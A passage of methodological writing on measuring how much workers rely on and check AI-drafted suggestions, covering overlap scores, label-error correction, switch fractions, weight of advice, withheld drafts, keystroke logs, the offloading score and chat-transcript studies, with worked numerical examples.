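The second doctor's twelve-word reply about ibuprofen contains ten runs of three words. Five of them, from "you can take" to "for the pain", also occur in the suggestion, so A is 50%. Suppose the doctor had asked for the draft by typing "Tell her ibuprofen for the pain is fine". Two of the five runs, "ibuprofen for the" and "for the pain", were in that prompt, so they count as the doctor's own and A drops to 30%.

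When an assistant drafts replies without a prompt, text it took from the customer's message or the order record, such as a product name, shouldn't count as the AI's either.

The score depends heavily on the length of the run. With n = 10, the second doctor's reply would score zero, since its longest match with the suggestion is seven words. With n = 3, the independent reply scores 10% because it happens to contain "for the pain". Jo and Raghavan used ten-word runs for the stories and three-word runs for the much shorter pitches. To catch paraphrase, they also built a version that compares sentences by embedding similarity, with a cut-off of 0.85.

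The different versions of the score correlated at 0.94 or more for the stories and 0.89 or more for the pitches, so they rank writers in nearly the same order. The percentages they give can still differ, which means the choice of version matters to anyone who wants to know how much of a text came from the AI.

Most writers took either a lot of the chatbot's text or very little. Rewarding originality led writers to take less. For pitches, the median score was 0.67 when the bonus depended on originality and 0.87 when it depended on quality. Pitches written for the originality bonus also differed more from one another on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

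The task may explain some of the high scores for pitches. Every writer had the same list of product facts, and the quality bonus rewarded conveying them accurately, so short runs of words could match the chatbot's text even if the writer hadn't copied it. Jo and Raghavan report that their main conclusions also hold with ten-word runs, which are much less likely to match by accident.

Writers could use the AI and still get a low score. In the story task, low scorers sent the chatbot almost three prompts each on average and spent about three minutes composing them. They were more likely than high scorers to ask for a complete draft, but then used little of its wording. In a study that kept only the final texts, they would look much like writers who never opened the chatbot.

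### Checking the labels by hand

Any cut-off or matching rule will mislabel some replies, and a hand-labelled sample shows how many. The sample should include replies with both low and high scores. Two people should label each pair of texts independently, without seeing the score.

Banstola and colleagues did much of this. Two researchers coded 30 tickets, settled their disagreements and fixed the definitions, then coded the other 78 separately. They agreed on 99.2% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions. Raw agreement can flatter coders, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

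κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement expected from chance. Kappa was 0.965, which is very high, even though the figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement (most of the 30 codes don't apply to most tickets). This kappa pools all 30 codes, however, including several about screenshots. It doesn't show how well the two researchers agreed on the difference between verbatim and modified use.

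Comparing the automatic rule's labels with the hand labels gives two measures of the rule's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of used suggestions that the rule labels as used, and specificity is the share of unused suggestions that it labels as unused. The same check applies to looser rules, such as the "highly similar content" test in the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

### Correcting the rate for labelling errors

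If the true rate of use is θ, the rule will report a rate p made up of correct and false detections:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and apply it to AI systems that grade other systems' answers. The correction works equally well for a rule that labels replies.

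Suppose a rule with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 labels 40% of suggestions as used. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If agents used 100 of 300 suggestions, the rule would correctly label 90 of them as used and wrongly label 30 of the 200 unused ones as used, for a total of 120, or 40%.

With these error rates, the uncorrected rate overstates how often agents use the assistant when the true rate is below 60% and understates it when the true rate is above 60%.

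With 10,000 replies in the log and a hand-coded sample of 100 used and 100 unused suggestions, the margin-of-error formula in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 40% around the corrected figure of 33%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 hand labels, so coding more replies by hand would narrow the interval far more than logging another 10,000.

Correcting the observed rate does not make a poor rule reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator would be 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by nearly seven points.

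The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It used 164 hand-labelled pairs to estimate the error rates of a program that detects similar passages in scientific reviews, then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs.

It is risky to assume that a rule based on word overlap has the same error rates for skilled and novice workers. Skilled workers may be more likely to put a suggestion into their own words, and the rule would then miss more of the suggestions they use. Suppose both groups use 50% of suggestions and specificity is 0.85 for both, but sensitivity is 0.95 for novices and 0.70 for skilled workers. The rule would give 55% for novices and 42.5% for skilled workers. Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity would widen the gap, to 59% and 41%. A researcher comparing the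 two groups therefore has to hand-code a sample from each and correct each group's rate with that group's own error rates.

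## Separating the AI's influence from what the worker would have written anyway

The correction for labelling errors requires an estimate of how often a rule wrongly labels an independent reply as copied. Comparing the suggestion and the reply more closely can't provide that estimate, because two people answering the same customer often write the same thing.

### When experts match the draft by coincidence

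A worker's message is most likely to match a suggestion by coincidence when the developers trained the assistant on experts' messages. In the American customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the developers trained the assistant to favour the kind of reply that top performers gave. An assistant like this will often suggest what a good agent was about to write. Novices' own replies look less like the suggestions, so a match is better evidence that a novice used the suggestion.

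Suppose experts and novices each see 1,000 suggestions and truly follow 30% of them. A matching rule has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.70 for experts and 0.95 for novices.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed | 300 | 300 |
| Followed, and detected by the rule | 270 | 270 |
| Not followed, but the reply matches anyway | 210 | 35 |
| Total that the rule labels as followed | 480 (48%) | 305 (30.5%) |

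A firm that had only the data in the bottom row would conclude that its experts rely on the assistant much more than its novices do, although both groups follow it equally often. Of the expert replies that the rule flags, 44% were not influenced by the assistant, compared with 11% of the flagged novice replies.

The correction formula corrects both figures to 30%, but only if the researcher knows each group's specificity. Hand labelling can't provide it here, because a person comparing the draft and the reply would find the same match as the program. A record of clicks and pasting helps, although it misses agents who retype a draft. Otherwise the researcher needs to know what these workers write when they haven't seen the suggestion.

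### When a rejected suggestion still shapes the reply

Matching can also miss influence. Bhat and colleagues looked for such missed influence in the logs of 1,291 people who wrote about social media in an earlier experiment. Of these, 462 wrote without AI, 423 had an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media and 406 had one whose suggestions criticised it. The researchers sorted suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction or global connections, and separated the words people typed from the suggested words they accepted.

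For each suggestion writers saw on a topic, their essays contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, about two of which they typed themselves. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it. If 20% of writers would have raised the topic anyway, about 29% would do so after seeing a suggestion. A log would record many of these suggestions as rejected.

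These figures may overstate the effect. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so somebody already writing about bullying was more likely to see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the groups given a critical assistant, a favourable one or no AI avoids this problem, because the assistant's stance didn't depend on what anyone wrote. The critical group gave more space to addiction and loneliness than people without AI, and the favourable group gave more to global connections. However, this comparison counts suggestions people accepted as well as text they wrote themselves. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided, so ordinary support drafts may steer people less.

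### Recording the worker's answer first

The most direct approach is to record the worker's own answer before showing the AI's, as Almog did with his picture labellers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as

switch fraction = (decisions switched to the AI's answer) / (decisions with initial disagreement)

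This estimates the reliance level γ defined earlier. The agreement fraction, by contrast, is the share of all decisions where the final answer matches the AI's. The next example shows why the difference matters for experts.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 100 |
| First answer already the same as the AI's | 90 | 50 |
| Initial disagreements | 10 | 50 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 3 | 15 |
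| Agreement fraction | 93% | 65% |
| Switch fraction | 30% | 30% |

The expert agrees with the AI far more often than the novice does, but only because she usually had the same answer to begin with. When her answer differs from the AI's, she is no more likely than the novice to switch. The choice of denominator therefore affects the comparison. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports switches as a percentage of all trials, including those where the person already agreed with the AI. By that measure, the expert would score 3% and the novice 15%.

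The switch fraction uses only the disagreements, which leaves little data on anyone who usually agrees with the AI. With 3 switches out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%, compared with 19% to 44% for 15 out of 50. In *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on AI predictions and explanations, the tests had too little power to detect differences once the researchers kept only the trials with initial disagreement.

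For written work, the first answer, recorded before the AI helps, can be a full draft or something shorter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 198 people wrote emails unaided and then revised them after AI feedback, and the researchers kept both versions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) collected three kinds of first answer from 1,501 British adults: a rating of a political proposition, a few bullet points, and a full paragraph. An AI model then used one of these to write a paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited it only 23% of the time. Researchers needed the earlier answers to check whether writers had approved a view that differed from their own. A support agent could similarly note her diagnosis in five words before seeing the AI's draft.

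Even a short note takes time, and writing the whole reply first removes most of the benefit of having a draft, so a firm could reasonably ask workers to write first only in a small sample of chats. The request may also change behaviour, because people tend to stay close to an estimate they have already made, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists among the possible reasons people underuse advice. A switch fraction from such an experiment may therefore be lower than the rate at which the same people follow drafts they see before thinking about the answer. There is also little evidence on professionals, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers.

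### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the worker moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an agent estimates that a delivery will take 10 days, the AI proposes 6, and she tells the customer 7. Her weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.75, meaning she moved three-quarters of the way toward the AI's estimate. A colleague who estimated 7 days from the start and also told the customer 7 has a weight of zero. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses this measure because a final answer close to the AI's can come about in either way.

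The ratio misleads in several cases.

| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Undefined | The advice may have made the agent more confident, but the formula divides by zero |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | The gap was so small that an ordinary second thought looks like an enormous response |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | −0.5 | The agent moved away from the advice, which may itself be a reaction to it |

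Researchers often drop rounds with small gaps and cut the remaining values off at 0 and 1. The cut-off at 0 makes a reaction against the advice count as no reaction. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested four minimum gaps, each with and without cut-offs, in a forecasting game with 69 players. In that experiment, these choices hardly affected the average weight, which stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 for advice labelled as coming from a company's AI and at 0.41 for advice from a personal AI.

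Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted one weight to all rounds together, which gives wide gaps more influence:

w = Σ (final − initial)(advice − initial) / Σ (advice − initial)²

Suppose an agent moves 8 units towards advice that is 20 units away, and 4 units towards advice that is 1 unit away. Her weights for the two pieces of advice are 0.4 and 4, which average 2.2. The fitted weight is (8 × 20 + 4 × 1) / (20² + 1²), or 0.41, which describes her behaviour better than the average does.

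An average can also hide different habits. Someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice has a mean weight of 0.3, and so does someone who adopts the advice completely in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports 0.3 as the typical result and warns that it may conceal such a mixture. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) deals with this by reporting separately how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

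People also follow advice more closely when they expect it to be good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the description suggested it would be good.

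Neither measure shows what workers would have done on a second look without advice. People catch their own mistakes when they reread a draft or reconsider a forecast, and Liu and Sinchaisri caution that a change within a round doesn't measure the effect of advice compared with no advice. To estimate that effect, researchers have to withhold the AI from some workers or some cases.

### Withholding suggestions at random

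An assistant can write a draft for every chat but hide it from the worker in a randomly chosen tenth of them. Because the choice is random, the two groups of chats are alike on average, so the difference in replies is the average influence of showing a draft. The log has to keep the hidden drafts so that researchers can compare them with the replies workers wrote on their own.

Hidden drafts also show how often replies match a draft by coincidence. In the earlier example, 30% of experts' replies might match a draft they never saw, compared with 5% of novices' replies. Subtracting these from the measured rates leaves 18 percentage points for experts (48 − 30) and 25.5 for novices (30.5 − 5). Showing the drafts therefore changed novices' wording more often, even though experts had the higher measured rate and the two groups truly follow the same share of drafts. The calculation assumes that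 replies match hidden drafts as often as they match drafts the worker saw but didn't follow, which won't hold exactly if workers mostly follow the drafts they agree with.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a court experiment that randomised which bail cases came with an algorithm's recommendation for the judge. This design lets researchers compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

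Researchers can also randomise which people get access to the AI. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Noy and Zhang, who gave a random half of several hundred professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. Access led to more emails containing the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". This is good evidence of the effect on the group, but it doesn't show which writers took the phrase from ChatGPT, since some would have used it anyway. Only about 80% of those with access used ChatGPT, so the comparison also understates the effect on those who used it.

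Withholding drafts can deprive workers of useful help, and in medicine it could be unethical. It may also change how workers treat the drafts they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an answer before the AI responded. One group got advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI then gave no advice on two randomly chosen tasks.

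Everyone got advice on the last two tasks. Among people in the top 30% for self-rated financial skill, those who had experienced the gaps switched to the AI's answer 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the gaps and the explanation together, so the explanation may account for part of the result. Even so, a firm that hides some drafts to measure how often its experts follow them could raise that rate. It can check by showing other teams every draft and comparing the two groups' rates on the drafts both see.

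### Comparing with texts written without AI

If researchers can't withhold suggestions, they can measure how closely texts that people wrote without AI match what the assistant would have suggested. For example, a company could run its current assistant on chats from before workers had it. The company would have to exclude any chats used to train the assistant, because the assistant may partly reproduce those replies, making coincidental matches seem more common than they are.

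*Inspo* (2023), a study of a writing tool, used a simpler baseline from within the same document. The researchers picked a random moment, looked at what the writer had changed five minutes later, and compared those changes with a random suggestion from that document. This accounts for similarity due to a shared topic, but it probably underestimates coincidental similarity, because a random suggestion may concern a different paragraph.

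In *Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered invented patient messages, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4, a language model. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also covered much the same content as the drafts. The drafts gave general education more often than the unaided replies did, and less often told the patient to come in for an examination.

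Agreement between doctors on clinical content also rose, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may have adopted the model's assessment. If they had used the drafts only to phrase their own judgements, their advice should have varied about as much as before. The doctors were told to edit the draft, which may have strengthened the effect, since doctors at work can ignore a draft.

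Welzel and Vincent built their experiment around a baseline of writing done without AI. They recruited 54 people online and excluded seven who had used outside AI tools, leaving 47. Everyone read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and did two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analysis task, they judged whether a character had been wise to wait for a friend, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from the friend's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with AI.

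The researchers scored how similar each text was to the AI suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen it. They compared vocabulary using Jaccard overlap, meaning using embeddings, structure using the grammatical roles of words, and sentiment by whether sentences were positive, negative or neutral. The table gives average scores without and with AI, and an asterisk marks differences with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

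| Similarity to the suggestion | Both tasks | Analysis (complete answer) | Creative (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.093 → 0.108* | 0.104 → 0.128* | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.025 → 0.042* | 0.035 → 0.061* | 0.015 → 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.642 → 0.676 | 0.670 → 0.707 | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 → 0.092* | 0.070 → 0.147* | 0.011 → 0.036* |

The baseline accounts for most of the similarity in vocabulary and meaning. People who saw the suggestion scored 0.676 for meaning, but people who never saw it scored 0.642 because they were writing about the same story. The sentiment score rose most, by 0.052 overall, more than doubling.

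Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. If they had divided the usual 0.05 threshold by four to account for testing four measures, the only overall result to remain significant would have been the rise in sentiment (p = 0.004), and the rises in both vocabulary and sentiment would have remained significant in the analysis task.

The effect was larger in the analysis task, where every suggestion was a complete answer, than in the creative task, where every suggestion was an outline. Complete answers may influence writers more than outlines do, or people may borrow more when analysing a story than when writing a scene. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that offered both kinds of help for both tasks.

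The writers' own reports are another reason not to treat the small rise in the creative task as evidence of little influence. Of the 47 writers, 37 reported using the suggestion, 22 in the creative task and only 15 in the analysis task. Of those 37, 22 said it gave them direction, while 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase. Of all 47, 28 thought they would have done the task differently without it. People can't be sure what they would have written, but an outline could easily shape a scene without leaving many of its words in the text.

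## Measuring how much work and checking the worker did

Comparing an AI suggestion with the worker's final text, however accurately, leaves out most of what the worker did. If a doctor sends an AI draft about ibuprofen unchanged, the message is the same whether the doctor spent ten minutes checking the patient's records or never read the draft. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people looked for faults in generative AI and could have an AI tool write up what they found. They submitted 150 of 160 such reports unedited. One participant said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". It's impossible to tell from the reports how many others also gave it little thought.

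To find out, researchers need a record of the process as well as the product. Each kind of record has gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time (from a suggestion appearing to the worker acting) | That the worker acted too fast to have read it | What the worker did during a long gap |
| Editing time (from opening a draft to sending it) | The most time the worker could have spent revising | How much of that time went on reading, checking or something else |
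| Keystrokes, clicks and pasting | What the worker typed, deleted or pasted, and when | Reading, thinking and work on other devices |
| Screen recordings | Whether the worker opened a patient's record or ran a test before accepting | Whether the worker understood what was on the screen |
| Chat transcripts | What the worker asked for, questioned or sent back | What the worker did with the answer afterwards |
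| Self-reports | Reasons, doubts and checks that leave no trace | Accurate frequencies and durations |

A short decision time is better evidence of how much a worker checked than a long one is. Most people need about half a minute to read 120 words, so an agent who sends a draft of that length after three seconds has at most skimmed it. An agent who takes three minutes may have looked up the order, or she may have been answering another customer.

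### Editing time in job applications

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter for the job they are looking at. The researchers define editing time as the time between clicking this button and submitting the application.

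Workers submitted more than 75% of the AI-assisted letters within a minute, and took five minutes or longer over roughly 5%. The researchers measured writing skill by scoring how closely the letters each worker wrote before the tool existed matched the wording of the job posts. Among 2,366 workers who used the tool, stronger writers took longer. Workers at the 90th percentile of skill averaged about 42 seconds more per letter than those at the 10th, and the overall mean was 71 seconds. Of the workers below the median for skill, 68% averaged less than a minute, compared with 51% of those above it.

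This suggests that skilled writers edit AI drafts more, but it doesn't prove it, because the comparison uses only times and not the changes workers made. A strong writer might spend the extra 42 seconds rewriting the opening, but she might also spend them rereading the draft, going back to the job post, or deciding what price to put in the application. A short time is ambiguous too, because a worker can delete the draft and paste in an old letter of her own within seconds. The 75% figure is therefore only a rough guide to verbatim use. Cui and colleagues exclude times of an hour or more from their comparisons, which removes long breaks such as lunch but not short interruptions such as phone calls.

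Workers were also more likely to get a job offer when they spent longer editing a letter. When the same worker spent an extra 3.2 minutes (one standard deviation), the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of only 0.44%. Because this compares each worker with herself, it can't be explained by better workers taking longer. But a worker may put more effort into applying for jobs that suit her, which she would be more likely to get anyway. Cui and colleagues say that the result is not causal.

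### What keystrokes and clicks add

More detailed logs can break elapsed time into parts. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed people using a chatbot for small tasks such as adding two numbers or summarising a paragraph. The average task took 86 seconds with AI. People spent 49 of those seconds, more than half, writing the prompt, before there was any suggestion to check.

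In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) reanalysed keystroke logs from 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. After accepting a suggestion, writers typically paused for 2.8 seconds, about nineteen times the usual gap between their keystrokes. That is long enough either to reread a sentence or to think of the next one. Writers later deleted 7% of the characters the AI had contributed, compared with 10% of those they had typed themselves. Davalos and Zhang note that the lower rate could mean writers accepted suggestions uncritically or that they chose good ones.

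They also looked at programmers, who kept only 14% of accepted code completions intact and discarded 62%. The 14% isn't directly comparable with the 93% of AI characters that survived in prose, because changing one word of a long suggestion preserves nearly all its characters but means the suggestion is no longer intact. The 62% discarded still points to a real difference. One explanation Davalos and Zhang offer is that faulty code fails when the programmer runs it, while nothing forces a writer to go back to a faulty sentence. The two groups also had different tasks and suggestions of different lengths, so the study can't establish the cause.

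In principle, timing can reveal a worker who hands the whole job to AI. Davalos and Zhang had no recordings of people doing this, so they simulated writers who pasted in 90% to 98% of a document and then made light edits. A program using only timing and the size of each insertion caught nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged one of the 1,447 real ones. It was much worse at telling ordinary AI use from sessions with little or no AI. A worker could also defeat it by retyping the AI's text at a normal pace. One who drafts in a separate program and pastes in her own words would look as if she had delegated everything.

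None of these logs records whether the suggestions were worth accepting. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. They had 77 people use the chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, while a browser extension recorded mouse movements, typing, copying, pasting and any idle period of more than three seconds. The researchers could then compare the behaviour of people who let many errors through with that of people who caught them.

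In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied on the chatbot tended to paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text. In both the article and trip tasks, some of the more careful participants read through the task page before turning to the chatbot.

Time is not a reliable measure of checking. In the survival task, some people who over-relied sat idle for a long time, went to the chatbot, and then accepted its wrong ranking, so they would look careful by decision time alone. Some also questioned the chatbot about its answers. This would look like checking in a log, but Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. Checking another source could expose a mistake that asking the same chatbot again could not.

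These patterns came from a broad search in which software sorted short stretches of behaviour into 154 groups, 54 of which held up on separate test data. Eighteen of those 54 had clearly high or low over-reliance, and the researchers interpreted them partly by reading participants' own accounts of their strategies. The patterns are useful leads for further research, but a firm shouldn't use them to grade its staff.

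### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over to AI, instead of how much of its text survives. Software first records the worker's screen, clicks and typing. A language model divides the recording into steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a button, and marks the steps that involved AI. It then replaces each of these with the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same point without AI. If the worker took n steps and the version without AI has m, then

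offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a developer adds a search page to a website in ten steps, two of them with AI. The model estimates that those two steps would have taken five and seven steps by hand. Without AI, the task would therefore have taken these twelve steps plus the eight she did herself, so m is 20 and the score is (20 − 10) / 20, or 0.50, meaning the tool saved half the steps.

Extra checking lowers the score. If the developer then spends ten more steps testing the page herself, n rises to 20 and m to 30, and the score falls to 0.33. A measure of retained code would stay the same if the tests led to no changes.

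To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher for the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
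|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of the final code that came from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental effort (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Only the offloading score differed significantly between the groups at the 5% level. This is weak evidence that the score is a better measure than retained code, which was almost three times as high in the one-hour group. With 20 people in each group, a repeat of the study could easily reverse the order of the two p-values. A better argument for the score is that it can count work by the AI that leaves no text behind, as when a developer lets AI plan a feature and then writes the code herself.

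The recordings also showed that developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26% of interactions and rejected it in 16%. Those with four hours reused it directly in 12% and rejected it in 23%. A language model assigned these labels and matched human judgement on 81% of a sample of 100 steps. Padmakumar and colleagues report that two human labellers agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.854. One of these last two figures must be wrong, because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement.

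The main problem with the score is that most of it comes from steps nobody took. On average, AI-assisted steps made up only 16% of the recorded steps in the one-hour group and 10% in the four-hour group, so the model must have written several human steps to replace each one. In one case, a developer accepted a batch of AI changes that made a page fit a phone screen, and the model replaced this one step with nine. The nine included running the tests and writing a description of the change, which a developer in a hurry might have skipped.

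Twenty of the developers each rated the plausibility of five such replacements from their own recordings. They gave more than 85% of them at least 3 out of 5, the middle of the scale, and just over 60% a 4 or a 5.

#### Offloading and understanding the code

After finishing, each developer answered ten questions about how their own program worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code. Padmakumar and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the score for answers that were "partially correct" on average. The correlation between the offloading score and passing was −0.145, so developers who offloaded more were slightly less likely to pass. With 40 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.44 and 0.17.

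Some developers did not fit this pattern because they had moderate to high offloading scores but still understood their code well. When the researchers left out this group, about 30% of the sample, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.440. This figure should be treated with caution because the researchers picked out the group after seeing the results, and removing people who don't fit a line always makes the rest fit it better.

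Five members of the group had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with the tool over the plan. Among developers who offloaded a lot and understood little, four of the seven who answered a survey question said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. Some in this second group didn't know that certain features were in their program. A high offloading score can therefore mean that someone is learning to do a task or that they have stopped paying attention to it.

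#### The simulated average user

The score assumes that everyone would have needed the same number of steps without AI. In the search-page example, the model estimated that the two AI-assisted steps would have taken twelve steps by hand, but an expert might have needed four and a novice twenty.

| Developer | Steps taken with AI (n) | Steps this person would need without AI (m) | True share saved | Score using the average user |
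|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Novice | 10 | 28 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The method overstates how much the expert offloads and understates it for the novice, so it could hide a large difference between them. For a novice who couldn't have built the page at all, no value of m would be right. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose an average user because an estimate from one person's short history would be noisier. Researchers could reduce the error by first recording each worker doing a few similar tasks without AI.

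### What chat transcripts leave out

Recording screens is expensive and intrusive, so the offloading score has been tested only on a small scale. Chat transcripts, however, already exist in large numbers. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot website of the AI company Anthropic, from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

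A language model put each conversation into one of five categories according to how the user mainly treated the AI's output:

- Direct use: the user appears to take the output as it is, with no follow-up questions or changes.
- Understand: the user asks for explanations or more detail.
- Adapt: the user reworks the output substantially for their own situation, often through further requests.
- Critique: the user challenges the output and asks for specific changes.
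- Reject: the user visibly gives up on it.

The model also rated how much was at stake. The lowest tier covered private tasks that were easy to undo, and the highest covered tasks that were irreversible or had major legal, financial or public effects, such as a regulatory filing. Direct use fell from 21% of conversations in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. Adaptation was the most common category in every tier, at 46%, 49%, 60% and 52% from lowest to highest, and rejection never exceeded 2%. In the highest tier, 21% of users mainly asked for explanations, up from 11% in the tier below.

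Shao and colleagues conclude that people rework AI output more as the stakes rise. That may be true, but conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 in the lowest-stakes tier. A longer conversation gives the user more chances to ask for a change, and one that ends after the first answer tends to look like direct use.

The transcript also stops when the user leaves the site. Someone who copies a letter into a word processor and rewrites half of it there counts as direct use, and so may someone who reads the answer, dislikes it and closes the window. Shao and colleagues point out that true unmodified use is therefore probably lower than their figures. The opposite error occurs when a user asks for three revisions and sends the last one word for word, which counts as adapting even though the AI did all the rewriting. "Direct use" and "adapt"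 therefore don't correspond to verbatim and modified use as defined here.

The researchers also checked the labels only lightly. For each question the model had to answer, they labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and compared their labels with the model's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the model's instructions until agreement on the sample reached 100%. A perfect score on examples used to tune the instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. The researchers had no access to the Claude.ai conversations, so they couldn't check any labels against them.

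They also tested whether the categories spread conversations out, using normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K

Here H is the entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly they are distributed, and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The engagement categories scored 0.80 on 10,000 WildChat conversations, so the model didn't put everything in one category. However, a model that assigned labels at random would score close to 1.

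### Comparing self-reports with logs

The simplest way to learn whether workers checked a suggestion is to ask them, but few studies make it possible to test the answers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, knows of only one study that examined the same question about AI and productivity in the same people using both a survey and a field experiment. In that study, METR's own trial with 16 programmers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. The programmers thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

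Measured times can also be unreliable. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers found it hard to record how long each task took because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running. In a February update, METR (2026) calls the times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. For these workers, neither memory nor timing measures effort well.

Yu and colleagues found similar gaps on much simpler tasks. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8 seconds. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study shows that expectations were wrong on average, but not which people were wrong. Forecasts may also be less accurate than memories.

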